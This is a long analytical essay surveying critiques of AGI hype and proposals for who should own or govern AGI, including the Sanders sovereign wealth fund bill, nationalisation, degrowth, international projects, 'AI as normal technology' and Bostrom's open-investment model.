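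In *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, Belsunces Gonçalves (2025) tries to explain why investors don't lose patience. Ordinary hype attaches to a product, such as a new kind of insulin, and fades when the product disappoints. What he calls *deep hype* is a promise to transform civilisation at some unspecified time, which hardly anything that happens now could prove wrong. He lists nine kinds of uncertainty that help to sustain it, four about AGI itself (what it is, what it is for, when it will arrive and how it will make money) and five about its consequences. Venture capitalists, who back unprofitable companies in the hope of enormous growth, have reason to encourage founders to promise too much. In April 2025 OpenAI raised up to $40 billion, the largest single funding round for a private technology company until then.

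The dates are a weak point in this account. O'Sullivan says that researchers have been promising human-level AI "in a couple of decades" since the mid-twentieth century, and that the date keeps slipping. But Belsunces Gonçalves quotes a 2011 forecast by Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, that gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2028. Belsunces Gonçalves also lists forecasts by Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who named 2026 as the earliest date, and Demis Hassabis of DeepMind, who named 2030. These forecasts may all be wrong, but anyone can check them within a few years.

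People can also use the promise of AGI to excuse present harms. The AI Now Institute calls AGI "the argument to end all other arguments", because its supporters can set almost any harm against the problems it will supposedly solve. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, has played down the climate harm from data centres by arguing that AGI has the best chance of solving climate change. The institute compares this with the Strategic Computing Initiative of the 1980s. The US government spent a billion dollars on that programme in the hope of general advances in AI, but it failed to meet its own goals.

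The evidence that such talk weakens regulation is mixed. Hanna and Bender claim that promises of AGI helped motivate a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, which the House passed in 2025 and the Senate later rejected, but they don't show that the promises changed any votes. O'Sullivan complains that President Biden's executive order on AI placed its strongest duties on the largest models, and that Britain set up a taskforce on extreme risks. Those measures may have been aimed at the wrong harms, as he thinks, but in both cases fear of powerful AI led governments to regulate more.

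O'Sullivan is more convincing when arguing that executives have gained authority by warning of catastrophe while building the technology they warn about. They have made themselves "humanity's reluctant guardians", whom governments feel they must consult. They know more about the models than most people do, but this doesn't make them experts on hospitals or schools. The AI Now Institute objects that nurses, for example, have to fight for a say in how hospitals use AI. It also cites a paper in *Nature* that reported more than forty new materials from an automated laboratory, but two materials chemists soon found systematic errors in the work.

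### AGI as the guiding goal of research

Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) make a narrower case to other researchers in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*. They describe six traps that pursuing AGI makes worse. For example, researchers may think they agree on a goal because they all use the same word. Vague goals lead to experiments that can't fail, and political choices look like technical ones. Researchers also take up goals because money or luck favours those goals, and they leave out the communities and disciplines that the work affects.

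The remaining trap, *generality debt*, extends Gebru and Torres's point about testing. A developer who relies on a system's flexibility can put off deciding what it is for, but someone has to decide eventually, and by then it may take more work.

They recommend pursuing many specific goals instead of one general goal, and giving the people affected more say. They also consider the reply that researchers could keep AGI as a goal and define it better, for instance in levels like those for self-driving cars. They admit they can't rule this out, but they think the term captivates the public so much that careful definitions won't stop people from using it to win money and power. They also object to having a single, unifying goal, which they think is what makes AGI appealing. Their argument doesn't depend on AGI being impossible.

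### What the systems of 2026 can do

These critics wrote mostly in 2024 and 2025, and AI systems have improved a great deal since. *The AGI Mythology* dismissed FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems, as a narrow test and a poor proxy for what the companies promised. When Epoch AI, which runs FrontierMath, launched its hardest tier in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. OpenAI's launch page *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026) reports a score of 98% for its new model. Between the two scores, Epoch AI corrected errors in the problems and cut the tier from 50 problems to 43, but those changes can't account for much of the difference.

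ARC-AGI-3 tests how well a system handles unfamiliar environments, all of which humans can solve. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026, the best of the leading models scored 0.50%. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026), the foundation reports that Astra scored 62.7% with standard software and 99.9% with software that included OpenAI's own methods for managing what the model keeps in view. The foundation treats 62.7% as the fair comparison and does not claim that Astra is AGI.

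The 37-point gap gives Roitblat some support, because engineers' work around the model made so much difference to its score. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues had also warned that earlier ARC tests were becoming another contest among companies, and scores on a famous test can overstate general ability. Both tests also have answers that can be checked, unlike much paid work. So these results don't show that any system can do nearly all intellectual work. But a single model did well on both advanced mathematics and unfamiliar puzzles, which makes it hard now to maintain that general systems are a fiction.

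The AI Now Institute's 2025 claim that no "profit-making use cases exist yet, or are even on the horizon" has also dated. In August 2026, Reuters reported, citing one source, that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July (*Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says*). The company may still be losing money, but its customers are paying for something they can use now, not only for a promise about the future.

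### If AGI is possible after all

The arguments about scope and accountability would still apply if AGI were built, and would probably get stronger. A more capable system has more uses that nobody has tested. Jaiswal reports Gebru and Torres's complaint that companies describe their systems as if they were people, which helps the companies avoid responsibility for harm. A more human-seeming system would make that easier. The builders' influence over policy would also matter more, because they would be advising governments on a product that really could replace workers. And even if AGI is possible, it isn't inevitable, since people might still decide not to build it.

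If AGI is feasible, Belsunces Gonçalves would have to give up more of his argument. He calls AGI a fiction "precisely because it is not technically feasible", and that is his main reason for treating the investment as speculation on a myth. He could still object that the public had no say in the investment.

The charge of distraction would also weaken. O'Sullivan objects that people discuss whether AGI will end all jobs while software already times warehouse workers' movements and monitors their bathroom breaks. Those workers need help whatever happens with AGI. But if AGI could take their jobs, discussing it would be part of protecting the workers.

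### Disagreements among these critics

O'Sullivan says his proposals, such as public ownership of computing resources and citizens' assemblies with real authority over AI, don't depend on whether AGI arrives. The AI Now Institute comes close to the ownership objection when it says that AGI, if ever achieved, would further concentrate power in the companies that already dominate. Hanna and Bender are more dismissive, and advise readers who hear about the promise or threat of AGI to ask what problem the speaker wants to cover up.

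People who make this case also disagree with other opponents of AGI about whether warnings help. The AI Now Institute thinks people who warn of extinction have sped up the industry as much as anyone, by making its products seem all-powerful and encouraging an arms race with China. Lovely makes nearly the opposite complaint, that critics who dismiss the technology leave its owners unopposed. For example, a union that believes a machine can't do its members' jobs has little reason to bargain over the machine before it arrives.

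Lovely's complaint is unfair to the AI Now Institute and O'Sullivan if it means that they don't oppose the owners, since they want to break up or share the owners' power whether or not the technology works. It is a fairer criticism of some of their remedies. A right to audit the software that manages a warehouse is very useful to the people who work there, but it won't help them if the owner no longer needs workers.

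## The case for building it only under different social arrangements

Workers who own a share of a business might still benefit from it even after their labor is no longer needed. Some critics would accept AGI on terms like that, or in an economy with different aims.

### Pueyo's firms without people

Pueyo (2018), in *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence*, presents the most radical version of this view through a thought experiment. He supposes that engineers have learned to give machines the goals they intend, and asks what would happen if superintelligence emerged in a neoliberal economy, where governments create and support markets but otherwise do not intervene.

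He begins with the question of which firms survive. Firms grow mainly by reinvesting what they earn, so those that keep the most will eventually outgrow the others, whatever the people in them want. Pueyo compares this to natural selection. He writes the earnings that all firms together keep as an equation, which in words is:

retained earnings = output − wages − payments to owners − depreciation − net taxes

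Normally a firm can reduce the subtracted amounts only so far, because the law may set a minimum wage and a factory can't run without staff. Pueyo assumes a neoliberal government, which removes the political limits, and extremely advanced machines, which remove the technical ones.

In Pueyo's scenario, wages fall to what people need to survive and keep working, or to nothing if machines are cheaper. Machines might not be cheaper, because most of them need scarce minerals, while human bodies consist of common elements that nature recycles. People might therefore keep jobs that require no great strength or intelligence, but senior managers would lose theirs. AI-driven advertising would also make people want more, so they would work longer for less.

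Payments to owners disappear next, because a firm that pays dividends to households has less to reinvest than a firm with no real owner or one owned by another firm, and so it loses to them. Governments get whatever taxes they can negotiate, and they automate more and more of their own decisions. Eventually firms produce mainly for each other's investment, which Pueyo says "would serve no purpose" but would happen anyway.

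Some writers on superintelligence expect so much growth that even a tiny share of it would make everyone rich. Pueyo replies that the growth might be in online services while food stayed scarce because firms wanted the land and energy for other things. A tiny share of income would then buy very little food.

The claim about dividends is the most original part of the argument and the least convincing. A company can pay no dividends for decades and still make its shareholders rich, because its share price reflects the profits it retains. Nonprofits pay no dividends, yet they haven't taken over most industries, partly because they can't raise money by selling shares. Shareholders can also replace managers who stop serving them. The claim about wages is easier to believe, because it requires only that employers compete on cost and have a cheaper alternative.

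Pueyo's hope that executives and shareholders will help change the system rests on the weaker claim, that they would lose their place along with everyone else. That loss would give them a selfish reason to help. If they would keep their dividends instead, they would not have that reason, and the ordinary ownership objection would remain.

Pueyo doubts that regulation alone would be enough, because governments find it hard to take back powers they have given to global markets and nobody knows how to write a law against dangerous software. He compares people living on the profits of firms that have no use for them to parasites, which generally die young and persist only by breeding fast. He would prefer *degrowth*, meaning a smaller economy based on sharing, redistribution and democratic control. Under degrowth, each firm's social and environmental conduct would receive an audited score, which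 customers and governments could use to help firms that pay well and use few resources grow instead of others. Even so, he expects people to find it hard to decide how far to develop AI.

His argument is a problem for milder reformers. A developer owned by its workers or the state is under the same pressure as any other if it still has to outgrow rivals to survive, so changing the owner won't help much unless the competition changes too.

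### An economy that aims at enough

In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) apply similar ideas to current policy. They argue that if an economy is not aligned with human wellbeing and the environment, AI systems developed in it probably won't be either. They call this the *economic alignment problem*, blame it on the pursuit of endless growth, and propose three main changes.

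One is *satisficing* instead of maximising. A satisficer aims to meet several thresholds at once without pushing any single aim to the extreme, and exceeding one threshold can't make up for missing another. Suppose a firm could raise its profit margin from 5% to 6% by dismissing a thousand people. A maximiser would dismiss them, but a satisficer that needed only 4% to stay in business and also had a threshold for employment would keep them. O'Neill and colleagues take their thresholds from the economist Kate Raworth's "Doughnut", a diagram with human needs on its inner ring and environmental limits on its outer one.

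O'Neill and colleagues also want caps on resources, because efficiency alone may not reduce consumption. If new chips halve the electricity needed for each answer and people then ask for three times as many answers, total consumption rises by half. A cap on the energy that data centres use, or a budget for compute, would prevent that. Either limit would probably also slow the development of AGI, much as Aguirre's caps would, though they propose it mainly for environmental reasons.

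Lastly, they would treat AI as a global *commons*, a resource that its users govern together. Many overlapping bodies would make the rules for data, energy and compute, so that neither a single government nor the market decided everything. The leading companies could become nonprofits under collective ownership. O'Neill and colleagues also see "a strong argument" for nationalising AI development or giving it to an international institution.

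They claim that the risks "would likely be much less" if people developed AI in a post-growth economy, one that aims at enough for all, though they don't claim that the risks would vanish. They would give tools priority over autonomous agents, but they don't call for a ban on AGI, and they imagine it helping to run "a new form of democratic socialism" by working out how to meet people's needs without relying on prices. Comparing the two kinds of economy doesn't settle whether a country that still pursues growth should build AGI, and all countries with large economies still pursue it.

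The comparison is partly persuasive, because companies with less to gain from being first would have less reason to race. But O'Neill and colleagues go too far when they say that developing AGI in a growth economy would mean training it to pursue exponential growth. Developers train models to predict text, complete tasks and satisfy users, and a company can pursue growth without training its models to pursue it. An obedient system would pursue growth if its owner told it to, but the problem would then be the owner rather than the training.

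### Public ownership

Socialists care more about who owns the economy than how fast it grows. In a 2024 article for the socialist magazine Jacobin, Lovely described obedient AGI as capitalists' ideal worker because it would need no wages and could not join a union. He reduced the whole dispute to capitalism against humanity. *Artificial Intelligence: Private Ownership, Collective Risks* (Akrawi, 2026) begins with Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and accused the two largest AI companies of "gambling with our lives".

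The Soviet Union is a counterexample to the idea that capitalism is the problem, because it had no capitalists yet built nuclear and biological weapons on a vast scale. China's government also directs a good deal of the country's investment in AI. Socialists can answer that the leading developers are still companies, and that a company has a simpler reason than a government to want AGI, because it keeps the savings on wages and leaves others to deal with the unemployed. That is a reason to expect capitalism to produce AGI sooner, but it doesn't show that a socialist government would refuse to build it.

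The most detailed proposal for public ownership is a bill that Senator Bernie Sanders introduced in June 2026. According to the summary *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, any company with at least $200 million a year in AI sales would pay a one-time tax of half its shares to a public fund. A company with other lines of business would have to separate them from AI. A seven-member commission would vote the shares. The president would nominate its members from names supplied by Congress, the Senate would confirm them, and no party could hold more than four seats. Their duties would include worker welfare, public safety and fair competition, but also financial solvency.

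The fund would pay out 5% of its value each year. *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from Bernie Sanders's Senate office, estimates that this could provide more than $1,000 for everyone in America. The sum is right, since 5% of $7 trillion is $350 billion, but these payments would use up nearly all of that money and leave little for the health care, education and housing that Sanders also wants the fund to support. To pay everyone $20,000 a year, the fund would have to be almost twenty times as large. It might grow that much if AGI earned most of what workers earn now.

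The senator's office also claims that the companies, not the government, would bear the losses if their value fell. That is true only in the sense that the government would have paid nothing for its shares. The annual payment would still fall with the share price.

Sanders justifies the tax in *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies* by arguing that companies built AI on "the collective knowledge of humanity", so the wealth must benefit humanity. But the bill would pay only Americans. If the fund divided the same $350 billion among everyone in the world, each person would get about $43. Reason's *No One Can Control the Future* (2026) rejects the justification because "influence does not create ownership". This is a fair point about debts, since a novelist who learned to write from library books doesn't owe the public half the royalties, but a government doesn't have to prove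 a debt to levy a tax.

Sanders's better argument is that a few people should not control something so important. *Collective ownership of AI*, a philosophical paper, weighs arguments from fairness against arguments from democracy. It finds the case for collective ownership strongest when private owners might gain enough economic and political power to threaten public institutions.

Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) judged the bill unlikely to pass while Republicans controlled Congress, but public shareholding is no longer only a left-wing idea. Reason complains that the Trump administration has taken about 10% of the chipmaker Intel and a "golden share" in U.S. Steel that gives it unusual power over the company. The summary of the Sanders bill notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have both proposed public funds with a stake in AI. Their proposals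 offered the public some of the income, but Sanders also wants the public to have half the votes, enough to block a shareholder resolution but not to pass one alone.

Others want the state to seize the AI companies. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, calls AI a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs shouldn't hold. Some readers thought he was proposing a bailout, so he explained in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* that he meant expropriation, and suggested giving the owners "$20 and bus fare". The US constitution requires just compensation when the government takes private property, so the government would probably have to pay much more. He also worries that AI is becoming embedded in the security state. Nationalisation could complete that process unless the security state changed as well.

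The security expert Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders (2026) argue in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* that the government should take over the two companies if investors lose faith in them, and align their models with democratic values. They say the founders of both companies feared unrestrained corporate AI but then gave in to the same market incentives.

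A less centralised option is the *purpose trust*, in which trustees hold a company for a stated purpose instead of for shareholders. Jacobin's *Put AI Under Social Ownership for Social Purposes* (2026) favours such trusts because several could coexist with different priorities. *AI as commons* argues for tools that belong to communities and cites the GovAI Coalition, in which hundreds of American public bodies set common standards for the AI they buy. Buying together gives them some influence over suppliers, but not the means to train a leading model themselves.

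### One project for the world

If competition makes developers reckless, public ownership in one country solves only part of the problem, because countries compete too. Some people therefore want a single project.

The national version is easier to imagine. *AI anxiety and the 3+ confusions of Bernie Sanders* describes a scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, in which the US government brings the AI companies and the largest cloud providers into a voluntary consortium as superintelligence approaches. O'Neill and colleagues quote Aschenbrenner calling it "an *insane* proposition" to leave superintelligence to a start-up. According to Futurism's *Insiders Afraid the Government Will Nationalize the AI Industry*, even Altman has said that AGI might be better as a government project, though he thought this unlikely on the current course. But Aschenbrenner's project would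 be American, and other governments would have good reason to fear it.

An international project would include those governments. O'Neill and colleagues suggest CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, as a model. CERN shows that governments can share an expensive laboratory for decades, though this has been easier because nobody expects its discoveries to help them win a war or dominate a market. CERN also has no power to close other laboratories, and American physicists ran competing accelerators for much of its history. An international AGI project would need that power to be the only one.

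A closer precedent is the Baruch Plan of 1946, in which the United States proposed that an international authority control dangerous nuclear activities everywhere. The Americans would have kept their bombs until the authority was working. The Soviet Union refused to stop its own bomb project on those terms and tested a bomb in 1949. An agreement to control AGI could run into the same difficulty, because whichever country was ahead would want inspections first and the others would want it to give up its lead first.

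Members would also have to decide where to put the computers. Even if they agreed on a system of votes, the host country would have the nearest soldiers and might be able to seize the computers.

### Consent before superintelligence

The demand for consent concerns who should decide and leaves the question of ownership open. In October 2025 a group of scientists and public figures issued the Statement on Superintelligence, whose text appears in *The perpetual technological cage*. It called for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". Akrawi reports that tens of thousands of people have signed it. *The perpetual technological cage*, written by a signatory, argues that without a global consensus everyone would share the risks but not the benefits.

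The condition about science mainly addresses the loss-of-control argument. The condition about the public partly meets the ownership objection, since people could refuse consent until they liked the terms. Lovely applies almost the same two conditions to any machine that could replace human labour. The signatories want to prohibit only superintelligence, so a developer could still use AGI to put most accountants out of work without the public's consent.

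They also leave open which public has to agree, and how to tell whether it has. An opinion poll in the United States would be a poor substitute for the consent of people in Kenya or Bangladesh, who would bear the risks too.

Consent given once may not protect people for as long as the owners use the system. Suppose voters approve superintelligence because its developer promises them a dividend, and ten years later a new government cancels the payments. If the system has made the government less dependent on those voters, they may be unable to withdraw their approval. Public consent would protect people better if they had to renew it and if refusing had some effect.

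### Three questions for any arrangement

The proposals can be compared by who could refuse a harmful use of the system, who would receive the income, and what would stop rivals outside the arrangement.

| Arrangement | Who could refuse a use | Who would receive the income | What would stop outside rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-public companies, as in the Sanders bill | Company boards, and the commission through its votes | Private shareholders and the American public | At home, the tax would reach new firms as they grew; abroad, nothing |
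| Full nationalisation | The government, subject to courts and legislators | The treasury | A ban could stop domestic rivals but not foreign ones |
| Purpose trusts or a commons | Trustees or communities, each for its own systems | The purposes or communities they serve | Nothing, without a separate law |
| One international project | Member governments, under rules they would have to negotiate | Members, under the same rules | A treaty with inspections and penalties |
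| A ban until the public consents | The public, until it consents; afterwards, unspecified | Unspecified | A worldwide ban with inspections |

A publicly owned developer would find it hardest to refuse a customer when that customer is the government. Anthropic could refuse to let the US government use its models for domestic surveillance because it was a separate company, although it then lost its government contracts. If Anthropic had been nationalised, it would have had to refuse its own owner. The Sanders commission would be more independent than a government department because it limits how many seats any party can hold. But a president whose party also controlled Congress could fill four of its seven seats with allies.

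A public owner could do better when the customer is a private firm. The commission could vote against selling systems meant to replace an insurer's whole claims department, which no ordinary shareholder would have reason to do. But it would also have to keep the fund solvent, and the fund would earn more if the companies sold more. Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *Bernie Sanders' AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan*, think AI companies that support public stakes expect a government that owns shares to adopt policies that protect their value. They would rather tax the energy that AI companies use and have the government build public AI models, so that it has less reason to favour private ones.

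The income has a similar problem. A fund that pays out 5% of its value each year needs dividends from the companies or has to sell shares. If the companies paid no dividends, the fund's half of the shares would shrink to about 30% in ten years, and the public would lose the votes attached to the shares it sold.

Rivals are a problem for every arrangement in the table. Critics told The Center Square, an American news service, that the Sanders bill would put American companies at a disadvantage and drive AI work abroad. The bill's rule against moving offshore to avoid the tax applies if a company still has its management in the United States or keeps mostly the same shareholders. The tax would not raise an existing company's running costs. But potential investors in a new company would know that half of it would go to the fund once its sales passed $200 million, and might invest in another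 country instead. None of this matters to someone who wants AGI to arrive more slowly, provided the other country slows down too.

### Whether a public monopoly would be worse

Many people who dislike the present owners would still prefer them to a single public owner. Companies with competitors have to offer something customers want, because customers can leave. A single public project with no competitors can ignore most people's preferences. Its leaders also have a reason to postpone sharing power, because they can always share it later but may not be able to get it back once they have.

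Power also changes the people who hold it. Most people behave decently partly because others reward them when they do and punish them when they don't. The head of an all-powerful project would face little of that pressure and hear little bad news from subordinates. Ambitious people would compete hardest for the job. Even if a saint got it, everyone else would live well only because the saint allowed it. The philosopher Philip Pettit would say that they were not free, just as a slave with a kind master is not free.

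Having several AGI projects instead of one would reduce these dangers. People could buy AI services from one project to help them resist another, and the projects could punish one that misbehaved. But the projects might collude, and they would find it harder to agree on strict safety rules.

In a November 2026 post for the free-market Adam Smith Institute, Tim Worstall is more optimistic about private power. He was replying to a Guardian article arguing that AI could put unprecedented economic power in a few billionaires' hands even if it stays under human control. Worstall assumes that AI will create vast powers, and he would rather "the money-crazed" have them than "the power-mad". He argues that someone who wants Ferraris may eventually have enough of them, but someone who wants to run other people's lives never stops. He recommends privatising all of it immediately.

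Worstall's distinction isn't much help with AGI. Someone who already has more money than they can spend and still wants to own the most powerful AI probably wants something other than possessions, and great wealth gives its owner much power over other people. Pueyo's argument also applies, because a person may lose interest in money, but a company under pressure to grow can't stop pursuing it. Worstall is right, though, that governments have police and prisons and companies mostly don't. Giving AGI to the state would combine two kinds of power that can now resist each other.

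Critics of public ownership add that private power fades on its own. The R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) observes that every technological revolution leads to calls for sweeping political control. Reason gives the example of Facebook, which politicians in the 2010s treated as a permanent public utility shortly before teenagers lost interest in it. But those teenagers could move to other platforms, while people who lost their work to AGI could not get it back by switching to another supplier.

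Supporters of public ownership can fairly reply that few of them propose a monopoly. The Sanders bill would leave the companies separate, and purpose trusts would increase the number of owners. The bill would still create a milder version of the problem, because one commission would own half of every large competitor and might not want them to compete hard. Weaker competition would raise prices, though it might improve safety.

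The other answer is that citizens can vote out a government but not a chief executive. This is convincing in a country with fair elections, as long as the government can't use AGI to get around them. The best reason for public ownership is that private owners could grow too strong for democracy, but a public owner could too. A project that answered to several governments and to courts, with no single person in charge of its appointments, would be safer than a department under one president. But it would take much longer to set up, and governments would have to finish before anyone built AGI.

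### The record of weapons programmes and oil funds

States have had sole charge of very dangerous technologies before. The Soviet government signed the 1972 convention against biological weapons but secretly enlarged its own weapons programme. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed more than sixty people, but officials blamed contaminated meat. The American atomic bomb project was also secret, and its workers had little say in how the government used the bomb. In July 1945 about seventy of its scientists signed a petition urging President Truman not to drop the bomb on Japan without first offering public terms of surrender, but the petition did not reach him before the bombing.

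This shows that a public owner without a profit motive can still race, take risks and lie. It doesn't show that private owners would do better, because governments have never let companies keep nuclear arsenals, and few people wish they had. The history is also somewhat reassuring. The United States was the only nuclear power for four years and did not try to rule the world, although it had few bombs at first. No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. But AGI could do work that nuclear weapons can't, such as collecting taxes or accounting, so governments with AGI might need their citizens much less than nuclear-armed governments have.

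Sanders's office cites Norway's and Alaska's funds as precedents for his. Both have invested oil money for the public for decades. According to the summary of his bill, Alaska's fund holds over $89 billion and paid every Alaskan a $1,000 dividend in 2025. The two funds are good evidence that a government can own a lot of wealth and share the income without ruining the economy. But the payments still depend on politics. In 2016 Alaska's governor vetoed about half of that year's dividend during a budget crisis, and the state's supreme court upheld the veto.

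Neither fund is a precedent for controlling an industry. Norway's holds small stakes in thousands of companies, mostly abroad. A better comparison for the Sanders bill is Equinor, Norway's main oil company, in which the state owns about two-thirds of the shares. Although Norway takes climate change seriously, Equinor still looks for oil and the state still collects the dividends, roughly as Schneier and Sanders would predict. Most Norwegians and Alaskans also have jobs, so neither fund has had to replace the wages of people whose work was no longer in demand.

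## The case that existing institutions can manage the risks

Unlike critics who want new owners for AGI, some people think today's companies, markets and governments could handle it, perhaps after some reform. They deny premise 3 of the ownership objection, that existing institutions will not restrain the people building AGI, but they disagree about which institutions to rely on.

### AI as a normal technology

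Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (April 2025) that people should treat AI like other powerful general-purpose technologies, such as electricity and the internet. They expect its effects to be very large but slow to arrive.

In "AI as Normal Technology", Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish capability, which is what a system can do, from power, which is what it can change in the world. A system that could run a bank better than its managers has no power over the bank until somebody gives it the passwords and the authority to use them. They argue that this distinction rebuts "the notion that human labor will be superfluous", even if AI becomes superintelligent (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2025). They expect people and organisations to keep control, and working with AI and controlling it to become a growing part of people's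 jobs.

In slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan divides the spread of a technology into four stages. Researchers invent a method, companies build products with it, individuals start to use the products, and organisations and laws adapt. A better model speeds up only the first stage. For example, once a model can read scans accurately, a manufacturer still has to build it into a device, a regulator has to approve the device, radiologists have to learn when to trust it, and insurers have to agree to pay for it. American factory owners could buy electric motors in the 1890s but gained little from them until the 1920s, because they first had to redesign their factories.

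In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (September 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people will have many chances to intervene, because AI does good or harm when people deploy it, not when they develop it. They add that a breakthrough tomorrow wouldn't undermine their view, since they never predicted that laboratory progress would stop.

This is a serious answer to the ownership objection because, if employers adopt AI over decades, voters and unions can respond while employers still need people, which gives people bargaining power. Narayanan and Kapoor also share some of the critics' worries. They think the most common danger is businesses using AI in ways that increase inequality, and they want powerful AI to be widely available so that no small group controls it.

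### What 2026 has done to this view

The economy has behaved roughly as they predicted. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (May 2026), the journalist Derek Thompson asked whether AI was normal and agreed with them about jobs. Economic growth was average, unemployment was below 5%, and employment and wages were rising even in some jobs that had seemed easy to automate. These figures are good evidence against sudden mass unemployment so far, but weaker evidence about AGI, because employers have not yet been able to buy it.

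Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in the guide that AI researchers were nowhere close to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. But a year later, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that it was starting to happen across the industry. Amodei runs Anthropic, so he isn't neutral, but he was using the claim to argue for slower development. They would reply that faster research doesn't speed up device approvals or factory redesigns.

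They had also written that keeping AI under control did not "even seem particularly hard". The Hugging Face attack makes that hard to believe, though the attack is mainly relevant to the loss-of-control argument.

Thompson thought AI's dangers were abnormal enough to justify extraordinary regulation. Kapoor and Narayanan answered him in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. They consider a measure more extraordinary the more it targets harms that have not happened yet, restricts people who are not responsible for them, or bypasses normal lawmaking. Nuclear weapons need enriched uranium, and even with that bottleneck governments have needed inspectors, treaties and sometimes military force to stop them spreading. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that AI has no equivalent bottleneck, and that open-weight models, whose trained parameters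 are public, are only a few months behind the best closed ones. A government that tried to hold AI back would need ever more control over what people may build and publish, so they also worry about concentrated power, but in the government's hands.

They would rather invest in *resilience*, society's capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. Programmers defended the internet without restricting access to computers. They paid people to report flaws, improved browsers and tested software automatically, often with the same tools attackers used.

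That works when both sides can use the same tool, as when a bank searches its own software for flaws before thieves do. It is less clear what resilience would mean for someone who has lost their job. A claims clerk can use AI too, but that doesn't make the insurer need her. She would need a different job or income support, and income support depends on legislation. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that "we are not great at normal policymaking", and blame vetoes and procedures that have accumulated in the US government over decades. They want people to repair the process instead of going around it. But by admitting the problem, they concede much of premise 3, at least for now.

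Slow change can also be hard to stop. If AI replaced 3% of the remaining human jobs each year and no new jobs appeared, half would be gone in about 23 years, and the loss might never be the main issue in an election. *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) objects that Narayanan and Kapoor are too quick to infer from AI's gradual impacts that it is like past technologies, since the effects may be gradual only at first.

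The distinction between capability and power is also a weaker answer to the ownership objection than to the fear of disobedient machines. It explains why a capable system need not take over, but the operator of an obedient system gains the use of its capability. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that organisations will remain in control, and that is still true when a company dismisses forty thousand people.

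### Shares that anyone can buy

Nick Bostrom, the philosopher whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* made the loss-of-control argument famous, has proposed a form of ownership that needs very little new machinery. Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, suggests that one or more companies build AGI under five conditions:

- People and institutions from many countries hold shares.
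- Something reduces the risk that a government will seize the companies.
- The companies adopt stronger corporate governance than usual.
- A government sets rules for responsible development, or enters a partnership with the companies.
- Countries add whatever international agreements are desirable and feasible.

Bostrom calls this "basically the status quo" or, more precisely, a model that the status quo imperfectly approximates. He says he is not highly confident in it and wants people to be able to compare it with other options.

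Under this model, a teacher in Nairobi could buy $100 of shares, which would be worth $1,000 if AGI made the company ten times as valuable. She would benefit even though Kenya has no leading AI developer and its government negotiated nothing. *Open global investment comparisons and critique*, a summary on the forum LessWrong, explains that foreign governments could invest too. A government that owned 2% of an American developer would gain from its success and so have less reason to sabotage it. But foreigners will buy shares only if they expect to keep them, so the model must reduce the risk of seizure. A measure like Sanders's tax of half the shares would deter them.

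Bostrom compares his model with three kinds of state-led project. Under one modelled on the Manhattan Project, a single government would own AGI and other countries would depend on its goodwill. Governments would share a project modelled on CERN, but they would first have to create it. Intelsat, founded in 1964 to run communications satellites, gave countries shares roughly in proportion to their use, and the United States held a majority at first. Bostrom claims that his model is more inclusive and practical and gives the parties better incentives, especially if AGI comes soon. Stock exchanges and company law already exist, while a treaty could take longer to negotiate than AGI takes to build.

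Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* favors an international project based on Intelsat. It argues that most of the benefit would come from giving the project a monopoly on developing AGI and making it harder for the leading country to slide into dictatorship. The shareholders in Bostrom's proposal could do little about a dictatorship. After Russia broke up the oil company Yukos in the 2000s, arbitrators awarded its former majority shareholders $50 billion, and Russia refused to pay. Property rights have been tested for centuries, as Bostrom's supporters point out, but they have sometimes failed when the assets were valuable and the state was strong.

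Ownership of AI is already spreading in one sense. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) estimates that about 40% of the stock market depends on expectations about AI, and that a record one-third of American wealth is in those shares. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* reports that Anthropic has confidentially filed a draft for a possible public offering, which would let ordinary investors buy its shares directly.

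But being allowed to buy shares doesn't help people who have no money to buy them. Federal Reserve figures show that the richest tenth of American households hold nearly nine-tenths of household-owned shares, and the poorer half hold about 1%. Suppose a worker earning $50,000 a year has $2,000 in AI shares, and AGI multiplies their value by twenty while eliminating her job. Her shares are then worth $40,000, less than a year's pay, while someone who started with $1 million in shares has $20 million.

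Buying shares in AI companies later is of limited use, because the price will already include the profits that other investors expect. The shares are still sensible insurance for workers, since they would be worth most if AGI did replace people, but those who most need the insurance are the least able to afford it. A government could solve this by giving everyone shares, but it would have to tax somebody to pay for them. Doing so would also weaken one of the model's advantages, which is that it requires little new political action.

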